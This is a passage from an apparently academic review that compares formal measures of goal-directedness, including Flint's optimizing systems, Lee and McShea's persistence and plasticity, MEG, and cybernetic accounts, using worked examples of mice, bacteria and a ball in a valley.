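His program starts with an estimate *x* of 1 and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (*x*² − 2)², which is zero when *x* is the square root of two. Each step subtracts 0.001 × 4*x*(*x*² − 2), so the first step moves the estimate from 1 to 1.004, and the estimate gradually settles at about 1.414. If someone overwrites the estimate halfway through, the program carries on from the new number and usually still gets the right answer. Changing the stored answer in the other program would just make it print a wrong one.

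Flint generalizes from examples like this one to *optimizing systems*, which tend to evolve towards a small *target configuration set* from anywhere in a larger *basin of attraction*, and continue to do so despite perturbations. A team of builders with a blueprint, materials and food is another example. If someone knocks down a wall overnight, the team will put it back up the next day. Billiard balls are not an optimizing system, because moving one changes where they all come to rest.

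We have to work out the size of the basin, and it can be smaller than it looks. Flint describes the square-root program as starting from any number the computer can store, but with the step size in his code, the basin doesn't include all of those numbers.

| Number written over the estimate | What the program does |
|---|---|
| 3 | Returns to 1.414 |
| −3 | Settles at −1.414 |
| 0 | Stops at once, with 0 as its answer |
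| 30 | Jumps to about −78, then to about 1,800, and never settles |

At zero, the adjustment is also zero, so the program stays there. From 30, each correction overshoots by more than the last, much like the fourth machine in the earlier table of feedback errors. The program is still robust, since any starting value between 0 and about 15 leads to 1.414. But we can only find out how robust it is by trying different values or doing the algebra.

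#### Three ways to compare optimizing systems

Flint doesn't combine the size of the basin and target into a score. He suggests comparing systems in three respects.

*Robustness* is how many dimensions of a system we can disturb, and how far, before it stops heading for its target. A self-driving car can still head for its destination if we move it to another part of the road, but probably not if we alter critical code in its memory. Counting dimensions is hard because the number depends on how we describe the system. A car has a few dimensions if we list its position and speed, but an enormous number if we list its atoms.

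*Duality* is the extent to which we can separate the part that optimizes from the part it optimizes. A robot that moves a vase is easy to separate from the vase. A tree is not dualistic, because no separate part of it grows the rest. It is also more robust than any machine people have built, because it can grow back after someone cuts it off at the base.

*Retargetability* is whether a tiny change can give the system a new target without making it worse at reaching targets. Changing a few values in the robot's memory could make it put the vase somewhere else, but we would have to change the DNA in all of a tree's cells at once to give it leaves of a different shape. *Mind Everywhere*, a framework for goal-directedness in biology, similarly includes openness to having the goal changed under plasticity.

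Flint contrasts his account with Yudkowsky's, which considers the improbability of the result and assumes there is an agent with preferences. Flint considers the whole physical system and doesn't assume that it contains an agent. The target set serves partly as a preference ordering, but it only distinguishes states inside the set from states outside it.

#### Is it just an attractor?

Flint acknowledges that his optimizing system is very close to a dynamical system with an attractor. Vanessa Kosoy, in a review printed with the essay, says it is exactly that. She also argues that the phrase "despite perturbations" adds nothing, because a system that reaches its target from anywhere in the basin of attraction will also reach it after a push that leaves it in the basin. The push only gives it a new starting point.

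Kosoy is right as long as the description of the system's state is complete, which Flint requires. Persistence and plasticity are then the same, because recovering from a push is reaching the target from another starting point. They can differ if we describe only part of the system. For example, a mouse may find cheese from any square in a grid and still give up if a shove frightens it. A description of only the mouse's position leaves out its fear, which is part of its full state.

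Flint is inconsistent about whether a satellite's orbit is an attractor. He says a satellite is not an optimizing system, because after a nudge it stays in its new orbit. Later he gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, an attractor in which a system repeats a sequence of states. The first description is right for an ideal orbit, since nothing pulls the satellite back to its old path.

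Kosoy's larger complaint is that the definition leaves out learning. In Kosoy's view, an agent must be able to steer many worlds towards its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without that requirement, a pandemic is an optimizing system too, because bacteria spread from many starting conditions. Flint accepts that optimizing systems are a wider class than agents, but Kosoy thinks he should have explained what sets agents apart.

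#### Whom Flint names

Flint compares his definition with Yudkowsky's and with Eric Drexler's work on AI services that are not agents. He says that *Embedded Agency*, by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, strongly inspired him. They showed that treating an agent as separate from the world it acts on causes many problems, so Flint studies whole systems. He takes two awkward cases, a bottle cap and a liver, from Daniel Filan, and the idea of an attractor from dynamical systems theory.

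The essay never mentions Wiener, Rosenblueth, Bigelow, Sommerhoff or Ashby, but its definition closely resembles cybernetic descriptions of goals. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* describes the goals of control systems as states they try to achieve and maintain "in spite of obstacles or perturbations". In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (2022), the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen interprets a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor of a dynamical system. He argues that this explains plasticity, persistence, negative feedback and "equifinality", or reaching the same end from different starting points.

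Heylighen and Flint therefore use nearly the same mathematics, except that Heylighen's equilibrium condition seems to exclude a ball that has come to rest in a valley. Heylighen's paper came out two years after Flint's essay, so Flint can't have used it as a source. Both could draw on dynamical systems theory, and Ashby had also started from stable systems that return to a resting state after being displaced, so a common background is plausible. But unless Flint has said elsewhere that he used cybernetic work, we can say only that his definition resembles Ashby's and Sommerhoff's work.

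### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea cite Sommerhoff, Nagel, Braithwaite and the 1943 essay, but not Ashby or Dennett. The philosophers they cite wanted to define goal-directedness, but Lee and McShea only want to measure it in systems that everyone already agrees have goals. They set no score above which a system counts as goal-directed.

#### Persistence

Their formula for persistence is

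P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R).

G is the number of moves towards the goal, N is the total number of moves, and R is the probability that a random move goes towards the goal. A system that always moves towards the goal scores 1, and one that moves at random scores 0 on average. The one-move mice score 1, 0.6, 0 and −1. Everitt and colleagues' formula gives the same scores to mice with a perfect sense of smell, because both formulas divide the improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement.

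R accounts for how the surroundings affect movement. A bacterium at the edge of a dish will tend to move towards food in the middle simply because it can't go any further out. In a corner of Lee and McShea's example grid, every available move leads towards the goal, so R is 1 and persistence is undefined. Elsewhere on the grid, R can be as low as 0.25.

Persistence can also vary from place to place. For example, a blindfolded person looking for a pizza in a large field might smell it only within 10 meters. Averaging over the whole field would mix a real search with aimless wandering, so Lee and McShea divide the space into bands and calculate persistence separately for each.

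Persistence is supposed to mean recovery from a disturbance, but their formula doesn't require a disturbance. They reason that what matters is whether a system moves towards the goal from wherever a push leaves it. This reasoning is much like Kosoy's argument about basins. Neither of their experiments deliberately pushes a system off course, so neither tests whether a push changes how the system behaves afterwards.

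#### Plasticity

Lee and McShea don't just ask whether a system can reach its goal from different starting points, because on a line or a flat surface with nothing in the way, even a random walker gets there eventually. Instead, they measure how directly a system travels. They plot the length of its path against its starting distance, fit a straight line with slope S, and define plasticity as

Q = 1/S.

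A system that goes straight to its goal has a slope of 1 and a plasticity of 1. If each extra meter of starting distance adds two meters to the path, the system's plasticity is 0.5. Biologists use similar ratios to measure how straight an animal's path is. Plasticity in this sense is easier to measure, but it differs from what Sommerhoff and Nagel meant. A resourceful animal that always finds its food gets a low score if its route is roundabout.

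#### A bacterium and a person

The first test used recordings of *E. coli* bacteria in a narrow channel, where the concentration of a chemical that attracts them rose steadily towards one end. These bacteria swim straight for a while, then tumble and set off in a random direction. Lee and McShea checked every half second whether each bacterium had moved up or down the gradient, which gave them about 265,000 moves.

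In the second test, a person slid one finger along grid lines on a metal plate to find a heat source hidden underneath. The person did this 40 times, always starting in the center, and on average first noticed the warmth about 3.9 grid units, or roughly 10 centimeters, from the source.

| | Bacteria | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Moves towards the goal | About 52% | 65–71% (1 to 4 units from the heat) |
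| Expected by chance | 50% | 38–44% |
| Persistence | About 0.04 | 0.39–0.48 |
| Plasticity | 0.71 or 0.50, depending on the finish line | 0.18 |

The bacteria's bias is tiny but consistent. A mouse that went towards the cheese only 52% of the time would have an MEG of about 0.001 nats. In the bands at the two ends of the channel, persistence was about −0.01 and 0.16, but Lee and McShea attribute these values to how they selected the data. The person's persistence was usually lower further from the heat, though still above zero at moderate distances. Lee and McShea suggest that the person avoided the edges to cover new ground, which R doesn't take into account.

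The tasks were so different that Lee and McShea warn against concluding that people are more persistent than bacteria. But they conclude that persistence and plasticity are partly independent, since the bacteria had low persistence and high plasticity and the person had the reverse.

The data don't support this very well. Suppose a mouse in a long corridor takes equal steps and moves towards the cheese with probability *p*, where *p* is more than one half. Its persistence is 2*p* − 1. It also gets closer by an average of 2*p* − 1 squares per step, so from *d* squares away it needs an average of *d*/(2*p* − 1) steps. In this simple case, its plasticity is therefore also 2*p* − 1, and the 80% mouse would score 0.6 on both measures.

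By this reasoning, bacteria with a persistence of 0.04 should travel about 25 units for every unit of starting distance, but the recorded paths lengthened by only 1.4 or 2 units. Moves of unequal length could account for some of the difference, but the choice of which bacteria to include probably matters more. Lee and McShea calculated plasticity only from bacteria that reached an arbitrary finish line while the camera was following them. Bacteria that wandered were less likely to get there in time, so excluding them makes the typical path look more direct. Lee and McShea recognize that this favored short paths but see no reason to think it biased the slope.

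The person's low plasticity also has simpler explanations. The person often had to search without any information before getting close enough to feel the heat. The starting distance was also measured in a straight line, but the finger had to follow the grid. A source 3 units across and 4 units up was 5 units away but took at least 7 steps to reach, so even a perfect searcher couldn't score 1.

Lee and McShea's thought experiment is a better argument that persistence and plasticity are independent. One person keeps a goal in mind but approaches it in fine zigzags, so nearly every move brings them slightly closer, but the path is very long. Another mostly makes small random movements but occasionally heads straight for the goal in a long burst. The first has high persistence and low plasticity, and the second has the reverse.

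These measures also work only if the observer knows where the goal is and the goal stays fairly still and attracts the system, so they don't suit a rabbit running away from a fox. Lee and McShea treat negative persistence as a chance result, so their account doesn't cover the cheese-avoiding mouse, whose persistence of −1 would soon be impossible to explain by chance.

### Work since 2025

More recent research has addressed the complaint that optimization power ignores effort. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, compare how much it costs a random searcher and a real organism to solve the same problem:

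K = log₁₀(cost of random search / cost to the organism).

The resource measured can be time, energy or anything else that both searchers use up. Each additional unit of K means the organism is ten times as efficient. A system that does no better than chance scores 0.

Their first example is an amoeba that follows a chemical trail for 100 micrometers, about ten times its own length. Wandering at random, it would need an estimated 15,000 to 20,000 seconds to cover this distance. A real amoeba takes about 100 seconds, which gives a K of 2.2 to 2.3. A different standard formula for random movement would lower K by about 0.3, so the result doesn't depend much on how random movement is modeled.

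The second example is much more sensitive to its assumptions. Barium chloride destroys the heads of planarian flatworms, but over 37 days the worms grow new heads that can tolerate it. About 2,700 gene transcripts change their activity in the process. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the worm has to find the right combination of ten of them, and that 100,000 stem cells each try one combination every 30 hours. Trying every combination would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds, so K is about 21.

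Chis-Ciure and Levin call this estimate very conservative, but it depends heavily on the assumption that the worm must change ten genes. If changing five were enough, K would be about 8.6. K would also fall if many different combinations worked. Nobody has established how many genes the worm needs to change or how many solutions there are, so the K of 21 reflects the assumed random search as much as it does the worm. Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that K is only as good as the baseline, and see an advantage in requiring researchers to state one.

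Chis-Ciure and Levin cite the 1943 essay when they describe living things as agents "in the cybernetic sense", and Dennett's intentional stance when they say that attributing cognition depends on the observer. They take most of their formal framework from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's work on human problem-solving. Their idea of intelligence as reaching a fixed goal by variable means, which sounds like plasticity, comes from the psychologist William James.

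*From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* proposes several measures for AI systems, including "goal persistence", the probability that a system's goal stays close to what was intended after a shock to the system or its surroundings. The name resembles Lee and McShea's "persistence", but the two measures can give different results. If an AI agent kept exactly the same goal after a shock but lost all ability to pursue it, it would have perfect goal persistence and no persistence in Lee and McShea's sense.

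The recent experiment closest to Flint's method is in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (Cool, Hartl and colleagues, 2026). They studied Lenia, a relative of the Game of Life in which cells can take any value between 0 and 1. Some patterns in Lenia, which researchers call creatures, hold together and travel across the grid. Cool and colleagues blocked cells from getting information from parts of the grid, then watched what four kinds of creature did.

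They first had to define recovery, since a creature's shape varies slightly even when undisturbed. For each kind, they took 5,400 snapshots of undisturbed creatures, calculated a typical distribution of cell values, and recorded the largest difference between any snapshot and that distribution. This maximum gives what Flint calls the target set a measurable boundary, and a disturbed creature has recovered when its average difference over five consecutive frames falls back below it.

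Three of the four kinds tended to turn away from blocked regions, although nobody had designed them to. The fourth usually died on contact. The team then placed a small permanent block at each point on each creature's body. Creatures made large changes of direction only when they recovered slowly and became badly distorted before recovering. Many regained their shape but moved in a new direction, and Cool and colleagues conclude that keeping their shape appears to be a more fundamental goal than keeping their direction.

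They reach this conclusion by checking which property returns after a disturbance, much as Nagel might have done. They also ask where the creatures belong on a "spectrum of agency", an idea for which they cite both Dennett and the 1943 essay.

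## What did the behavioral-fit measures keep and lose of the intentional stance?

Behavioral-fit measures keep the central idea of the intentional stance: we are justified in ascribing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict it. MacDermott and colleagues were inspired by Kenton and colleagues' *Discovering Agents*, but wanted to keep more of Dennett's account than it had. *Discovering Agents* sorts systems into agents and non-agents, and requires some variables in its causal model to represent utility from the start. MacDermott and colleagues' measure, MEG, gives a score instead of a yes or no. It treats a utility function as a supposed mental state, which we add to the model and judge by how much it improves our predictions.

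The measures can also attribute a goal to an agent that fails to achieve it. MEG covers every level of success an agent could have, and Orseau and colleagues average over every error rate, so a mouse can miss the cheese and still count as wanting it.

The behavioral-fit measures also keep degrees of goal-directedness, but the degrees mean something different. For Dennett, the more interpretations fit a thermostat equally well, the further it is from a person. MEG adds up evidence over decisions, so a cheese-seeking mouse that makes 1,000 two-way moves scores 693 nats, while a chess player who finds the one best move out of 30 on each of 40 turns scores at most 136. The mouse scores higher because we have watched it make more decisions, not because it has more of a purpose. Dividing by the number of decisions puts the chess player ahead, by 3.4 to 0.69, but only because chess offers more options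 per move.

### When the mouse is mistaken

Dennett predicts behavior from desires and beliefs together. With MEG, we ascribe a utility function to the agent but no beliefs. We calculate expected utility from a causal model of the real situation, so in effect we assume that the agent knows how its actions lead to outcomes.

Suppose the cheese-avoiding mouse wants cheese but confuses left and right. When the smell comes from the left, it believes the cheese is on the right, so it always goes the wrong way. Another mouse with a good sense of direction dislikes cheese and makes the same moves. Both get the same MEG as the cheese-seeking mouse. We could write the false belief into the causal model, so that the mouse is modeled as planning with reversed directions. The assumption that it wants cheese would then predict every move, but the assumption that it dislikes cheese already did so under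 the original model, so the score would be 0.69 either way.

Adding a minus sign to the scores of policies that do worse than chance, as MacDermott and colleagues suggest, doesn't solve this. The mouse that dislikes cheese then scores −0.69 for the goal of getting cheese and +0.69 for the goal of avoiding it, which seems right. But the mouse with reversed directions gets the same two scores, so it gets the lowest possible score for the goal it actually has. The unsigned measure, which MacDermott and colleagues use for simplicity, at least scores both goals equally.

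Everitt and colleagues also have a signed measure, and call worse-than-random results "anti-goal-directedness." Their approach can make the distinction because it compares a system with what it could achieve given its abilities. Suppose we test the mouse's sense of direction separately and find that it always picks the wrong side. A simulated mouse that follows this sense of direction never gets any cheese either. The actual and simulated results are equally far below chance, so the mouse scores 1, which means full goal-directedness. But this method requires a way to test what the mouse believes without relying on its pursuit of cheese.

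We could also hide the smell and let both mice see the cheese. The mouse that wants the cheese should then go to it, and the other should still stay away. This test works only if we assume that both mice pursue their goals sensibly.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that without that assumption, an agent's behavior does not determine its preferences. They describe an agent as a reward function plus a *planner*, whatever turns the reward into behavior, biases included. For any planner, we can define an opposite planner that treats each reward as the first would treat its negative. If we reverse both the planner and the reward, the behavior stays the same in every situation. No experiment on behavior can therefore distinguish a sensible mouse that hates cheese from a perverse mouse that loves cheese but always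 acts to get as little of it as possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't rule out the perverse mouse, even though it sounds needlessly complicated. A reasonable programming language needs only a few extra symbols to reverse a planner and a reward, so the two descriptions are about equally long. Some absurd descriptions are shorter than a realistic one, such as a description in which a person has no preferences and a planner that outputs whatever the person does. A realistic description has to specify the person's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and a full account would have to give the size of this effect separately for chocolate and for wine.

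Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what agents tend to want and how rational they are, and can't get these from observation alone. They don't cite Dennett, but his rules about which beliefs and desires a system ought to have are assumptions of this kind. MEG has no equivalent rules. It can show that a mouse responds reliably to the position of the cheese, but we need to know something about mice to say that the mouse wants the cheese.

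### Putting beliefs back

Another test for beliefs is whether they change as they should. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo start from a complete description of how a machine's internal state changes and look for an *interpretation map*, which assigns each internal state a probabilistic belief about the outside world. When an input moves the machine to a new state, the belief assigned to that state must be the one that Bayes' rule gives. The machine must also take the best action, given those beliefs, for a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem in which a decision-maker tries to earn rewards but sees only signals of the world's hidden state.

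In their example, the machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability the machine assigns to the world being in the first of two hidden states. Suppose the number is 0 and the machine takes the first of its two actions. According to the POMDP, the hidden states are now equally likely. The machine then receives a signal that is three times as likely in the second state as in the first. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the first state should now be 0.25, and the machine's number does change to 0.25.

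This kind of check can distinguish a false belief from an aversion if the mouse can learn. Suppose a mouse's nose is right on four days out of five, but the mouse starts out 90% sure that it is *wrong* on four days out of five. The mouse wants cheese, so it goes the opposite way from the smell. Each day that the nose is right multiplies the odds in favor of a good nose by four. After two such days, the odds against a good nose have fallen from 9:1 to 9:4 to 9:16, so on the third day the mouse follows its nose. A mouse that dislikes cheese would have no reason to change direction.

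The beliefs in an interpretation must be consistent but need not be true, so the machine could be in an environment completely unlike the one it supposedly believes in. Biehl and Virgo can therefore represent ordinary mistakes that MEG leaves out. But they need to know the machine's inner workings, while MEG needs only its policy. They also require exact Bayesian updating and optimal action, a standard that real mice probably don't meet. For them, an agent is a system together with a consistent interpretation, whether or not the interpretation helps anyone predict the system.

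Consistency is easy to achieve. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove that if a system can keep itself and its surroundings within some set of good states, an observer can always interpret it as having beliefs about its surroundings, updating them consistently and expecting its goal to stay satisfied. These beliefs list what is possible and don't include probabilities. Even a doorstop can have beliefs in this sense. It has only one internal state, so it has a single, unchanging belief that the world is in one of the states from which its goal will stay satisfied.

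Virgo and colleagues don't think we should take the doorstop's belief seriously. They suggest that researchers could score interpretations numerically to find the better ones, but they don't propose a score. Their paper draws on both traditions, since it reworks Conant and Ashby's theorem about regulators and builds on a research program that aims to formalize Dennett's intentional stance.

### Better than what?

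Dennett answered the problem of the lectern by saying that its supposed desires don't improve on what we could already predict. MEG, however, compares a goal only with random action. Suppose we describe a falling stone as choosing among eight directions. It always goes down, so a desire to be near the ground predicts its choice perfectly and scores ln 8, or 2.08 nats, three times as much as the cheese-seeking mouse. Gravity predicts the fall just as well, but it isn't part of MEG's comparison. We could refuse to treat the stone's direction as a decision, but then we would be relying on our own judgment that stones don't have goals.

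Orseau and colleagues do include a rival, the device description. We might try to repair MEG the same way, by subtracting the score of the best mechanical rule. For a mouse that always goes left, "wants the left square" scores 0.69 nats if the mouse's goal can depend on which square it ends in. "Goes left" scores the same, so the difference is zero, as we want.

But the difference is also zero for the cheese-seeking mouse, because "goes towards the smell" predicts its moves as well as "wants cheese" does. No goal can predict a system's behavior better than the best rule, because the system's policy is itself a rule, and nothing is more accurate than a full list of what the system does in each situation.

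A goal can explain behavior better than a rule only if the rule is penalized for its length. Suppose a maze has 100 squares, and the mouse and the cheese can each be on any of them. That makes 10,000 situations, and a rule that lists one of four moves for each takes 20,000 bits. A map of the maze and the statement that the mouse wants the cheese would take far fewer. Penalizing length can therefore restore the comparison with a rival stance, but we then have to decide how much to penalize each extra bit, which Orseau and colleagues found hard to do without arbitrary choices.

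Their general theory also allows for beliefs, since the agent's model of its environment can be wrong and the agent can improve it from experience by Bayes' rule. However, the observer has to supply this model. The formula averages over possible goals but not over possible beliefs, and in the experiments the triangle is assumed to plan its route with an accurate map. To recognize a mouse with reversed directions, we would have to add that possibility ourselves.

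### Situations that never come up

Much of the intentional stance's usefulness comes from predicting behavior in new situations. In Dennett's imagined experiment, we expect the mouse to take an extra step when somebody moves the bar, even though it has never had to before. MEG measures how well a goal predicts behavior only in the situations that occur, weighted by how often they occur. As a result, MacDermott and colleagues warn, two almost identical policies can get very different scores.

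For example, suppose a mouse chooses between two rooms and then makes 100 moves. Before each move, a new piece of cheese appears on its left or right. In the first room the mouse always goes to the cheese, and in the second it moves at random. This mouse chooses the first room. Another mouse would behave the same way in each room, but it chooses the second.

| How the mice get into a room | MEG of the first mouse | MEG of the second mouse |
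|---|---|---|
| Each chooses its own room | 69 | 0 |
| We put them in each room half the time | 13 | 13 |
| We put them in the first room nine times in ten | 49 | 49 |

Putting the mice in the rooms ourselves removes the difference between the mice. But their score then depends on how often we use each room, and nothing about the mice makes 13 a better answer than 49.

The same limitation makes it hard to tell a real goal from something that happens to accompany it. If the cheese always lies under a yellow lamp, wanting cheese and wanting to be under the lamp predict the same moves. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that deliberately changing the environment, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate true goals from spurious ones, but they leave this to future work. Even without such changes, a record of behavior isn't enough to compute MEG, because we also have to know how much utility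 other policies would have achieved in the same environment.

### Can we always find a goal?

McGregor, timorl and Virgo's two papers show how much freedom an observer has when choosing beliefs and goals together to attribute to a system. They represent both with an imagined environment, which they call a *teleo-environment*. It responds to the system's actions with signals and sometimes registers a success, which the system may not be able to detect. We can interpret the system as an agent in that environment if no other policy has a better chance of succeeding at least once.

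In the first paper, McGregor and colleagues explain why every deterministic policy is the only optimal policy for some teleo-environment, namely one in which departing from that policy even once makes success impossible. The always-left mouse, for example, might believe that a single step to the right would ruin everything. A policy that involves chance can't be the only optimal one, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies, and if the mixture is optimal then so are they. But it can be one of many optimal policies. If we suppose the 80% mouse believes that nothing it does makes any difference, then whatever it does is optimal. Every system therefore has at least a trivial interpretation.

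Beliefs and goals are hard to separate in this framework. Suppose a mouse needs to find cheese only once and can't tell whether it has already done so. There is a 90% chance that it has, in which case the next piece is on the left. Otherwise, it's on the right. The mouse should go right, because its choice matters only if it hasn't succeeded yet. An observer who knew only that it wanted cheese might think it believed the cheese was probably on the right. McGregor and colleagues show that we can always interpret an optimal system as updating its beliefs by Bayes' rule and assuming at each step that it has not yet succeeded.

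In the second paper, McGregor and colleagues doubt that we can tell devices from agents in the way Orseau and colleagues propose, because every deterministic device is also a perfect agent for some belief and goal. A belief that one wrong step would ruin everything is a terrible explanation of why a mouse goes left, but the theorem gives no reason to reject it. The first paper admits that the framework has no way to say that the intentional stance is more productive for some systems than for others, which is a crucial part of Dennett's idea.

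McGregor and colleagues suspect that the answer lies in limits on what a system can remember or compute. The second paper uses a version of the absent-minded driver puzzle, in which a driver must take the second of two identical exits to get home but can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always exits, he leaves too early, and if he never exits, he misses his turn. His best strategy is to exit with probability one half each time, which gets him home a quarter of the time. So random behavior can be uniquely optimal given his poor memory.

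MEG has its own version of the triviality problem, because any deterministic policy gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes would not be very informative. They avoid the problem by fixing in advance which variables a goal can depend on and leaving out the system's own actions. They mention penalizing complicated utility functions as an alternative.

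Fixing the variables works only because MEG doesn't ascribe beliefs. If we could assume the always-left mouse believes the cheese is on the left whatever it smells, a desire for cheese would predict every move, and the mouse's score would rise from 0 to 0.69. We could explain any deterministic mouse's behavior by a desire for cheese if we ascribed suitable false beliefs to it. Anyone who adds beliefs to MEG will therefore have to restrict them too, perhaps by following Dennett's rule that we ascribe true beliefs unless we have a special explanation for a false one.

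### Is the score objective?

If we fix the variables in advance, somebody has to choose them. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that this kind of dependence on a model prevents any measure of goal-directedness from being objective.

Some of their examples are less damaging to MEG than they seem. They say that every policy in the grid without cheese is equally goal-directed towards cheese, because every policy gets the highest score available, but that score is zero, the same as for random behavior. MEG also gives zero to the mouse in their similar example, which ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. The grid without cheese does reveal a weakness in MEG, since a mouse that searches every corner for cheese also scores zero. As with the knight looking for the Grail, we can recognize this mouse's goal only by ascribing a false belief to it. The weakness comes from leaving out beliefs, and it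 would remain even if everyone agreed on the variables.

Rajcic and Søgaard's point about detail is stronger. A mouse might want this piece of cheese or any piece, and might want to eat it now or keep it for later. We can always add another condition to the description of a goal, and there may be no experiment that settles which description is right. They also imagine two mice that choose simultaneously and yet see each other's choices. If one walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The first mouse may be reasoning about the second in the same way, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. The causal model is also circular, because each choice depends on the other. Letting each mouse see only the other's previous move would remove the circle, but the mice would still have to guess each other's strategies.

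Looking inside the system may not settle the matter either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then tried to train a classifier to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that goals aren't directly encoded in the weights. However, the networks had learned to do different things, so running them on examples from each task would presumably have distinguished them easily. The experiment shows that goals are hard to identify from raw weights, but it leaves open whether other internal evidence would work better.

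MacDermott and colleagues can accept that the choice of variables matters, because they describe MEG as the *evidence* a set of variables provides about a policy's goal-directedness. A low score may just mean that we measured the wrong variables. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, gives a similar answer to the worry that goals are only interpretations. It holds that a measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate objectives.

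This reply is good but limited. Once we have specified the variables, the possible utility functions and the environment, the 80% mouse scores 0.19 nats no matter who does the calculation. Dennett claimed roughly this kind of objectivity for the intentional stance. We choose whether to adopt it, but our choice doesn't determine whether it works. Virgo and colleagues likewise say that the observer chooses an interpretation, but that the patterns that make it possible are real. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. But they deny that the score reveals a property the system has independently of any model, and MacDermott and colleagues' formula gives no reason to think that it does.

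## What did the outcome-robustness measures keep and lose of the cybernetic account?

Flint cites nobody from cybernetics, but his definition keeps much of what Sommerhoff and Ashby looked for in a goal-seeking system. It requires something close to plasticity and persistence, which Lee and McShea measure, and both accounts allow for degrees of goal-directedness.

Neither account requires a mind. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint considers what might be directing the growth of a tree. Natural selection helped produce the seed, but it isn't present where the tree grows. The tree's DNA is present, but it can do nothing without the rest of the cell, and damaging it in a few cells would hardly affect the tree. Flint thinks people expect a central intention because they assume their own minds have one, and he suspects that even human minds are less centralized than they seem. He leaves open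 whether optimization requires intentions, but his definition doesn't mention them.

### Optimization power keeps only the result

Yudkowsky's optimization power keeps much less of the cybernetic account. Suppose a ship is in one of 1,024 equal squares of sea. A torpedo changes course until it reaches the ship. A gun fires at one square, regardless of where the ship is, and happens to hit the ship. If we prefer a hit, both results are in the top 1/1,024 of outcomes, so both score 10 bits. For Rosenblueth and colleagues, the torpedo was purposeful and the gun was not. The formula can't reflect this difference because it scores only the outcome, and the torpedo makes all its corrections before then.

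Repeating the trial with the ship in different squares restores the difference between the torpedo, which averages 10 bits, and the gun, which averages about 0.01 bits. But then we have added the disturbances ourselves, and the formula doesn't specify which ones to include.

Optimization power keeps Ashby's interest in how narrow the outcomes are, and it handles partial success better than Flint's definition. Kosoy points out in a review of Flint's essay that improbability varies continuously, whereas a system either reaches a target set or doesn't. Flint runs into this problem in his example of a person trying to get rich, since a bank balance has no upper limit. If the target is a million dollars, someone who makes $999,999 fails as completely as someone who makes nothing. Yudkowsky's formula would give the first person almost as many bits as a millionaire.

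### Returning without an error signal

In the 1943 account of feedback, the remaining error controls what a system does next. Flint requires only that the system end up in its target set. His square-root program also uses the remaining error, since the size of each adjustment depends on how far *x*² is from 2, but other optimizing systems don't.

A mouse that wanders at random along a corridor and stops when it bumps into cheese at one end will eventually reach the cheese from any starting point, even if somebody moves it on the way, so it seems to satisfy Flint's definition. But it gets no signal from the cheese until it arrives, unlike a mouse that uses the smell to choose its direction. If both start five steps from the cheese in a corridor ten steps long, the wandering mouse takes 75 steps on average and the other takes five. Lee and McShea's persistence formula distinguishes the two,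 giving the wandering mouse about 0 and the other 1.

Sommerhoff and Ashby had already stopped treating feedback as essential to purpose. According to Okasha, Mayr also thought that feedback made goal-directed processes more precise but was not what made them goal-directed. On this point Flint departs from the 1943 essay but not from the rest of the tradition.

Flint also drops the essay's distinction between active and passive behavior, which matters more for simple physical systems. In a shallow valley shaped like a parabola, the force on a ball is roughly proportional to its distance from the bottom, so the ball obeys nearly the same equation as a simple feedback device. Rosenblueth and colleagues could distinguish the two by their sources of energy. Whoever lifts the ball up the slope supplies the energy that brings it back, whereas a torpedo carries its own energy and uses signals from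 the target ship only to steer. Flint can't easily make this distinction, because his closed system includes every source of energy.

### A ball in a valley, with and without a robot

Flint's ball rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley, even if we change its position or speed on the way. He counts the ball and valley as a weak optimizing system because so many other changes, such as turning the ball into a cube, would stop it.

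We can apply Sommerhoff's directive correlation by treating the ball's release point as the coenetic variable, the force on the ball as the response, and the ball's position as the circumstance. A rightward force acts on a ball on the left side, and a leftward force acts on a ball on the right. Both combinations bring the ball to the bottom, whereas a mismatched pair, such as a rightward force on a ball already on the right, would push it further up. The ball therefore seems to meet all three of Sommerhoff's requirements.

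But the mismatched pair can't occur, because the slope under the ball determines the force. Unlike a hunter, who can aim at the wrong place, the ball can't roll the wrong way unless someone reshapes the valley. The independence condition that Nagel took from Sommerhoff therefore excludes the ball, at least on its plainest reading.

Without the independence condition, almost any solid object would qualify. A wall pushes back on a tennis ball exactly where the ball hits it and with just enough force to stop it, so we could call the wall's push a matched response. Flint has no equivalent condition, so the ball in the valley counts as an optimizing system.

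He then adds a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom. If someone blocks the slope with a barrier, the robot can lift the ball over it. The robot's movements depend on where the ball and the barrier are, but its arm could have been somewhere else, so this system also meets the independence condition. Sommerhoff and Nagel treat the difference between the ball and the robot as one of kind, but Flint treats it as one of degree and describes a range of increasingly robust systems between them.

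However, Flint points out that the robot also adds ways to disrupt the system with tiny changes, such as cutting a wire or altering one bit of memory. Breaking the robot may do little harm, because the ball will still roll down if nothing is in its way. Reversing a sign in the robot's code is more serious if it makes the robot carry the ball to the highest point instead. No change that small could do this to a ball without a robot. Each system withstands something the other doesn't, so we can rank them only if we decide which disturbances matter more. The same problem arose for Sommerhoff's measure with two hunters who could hit different kinds of birds.

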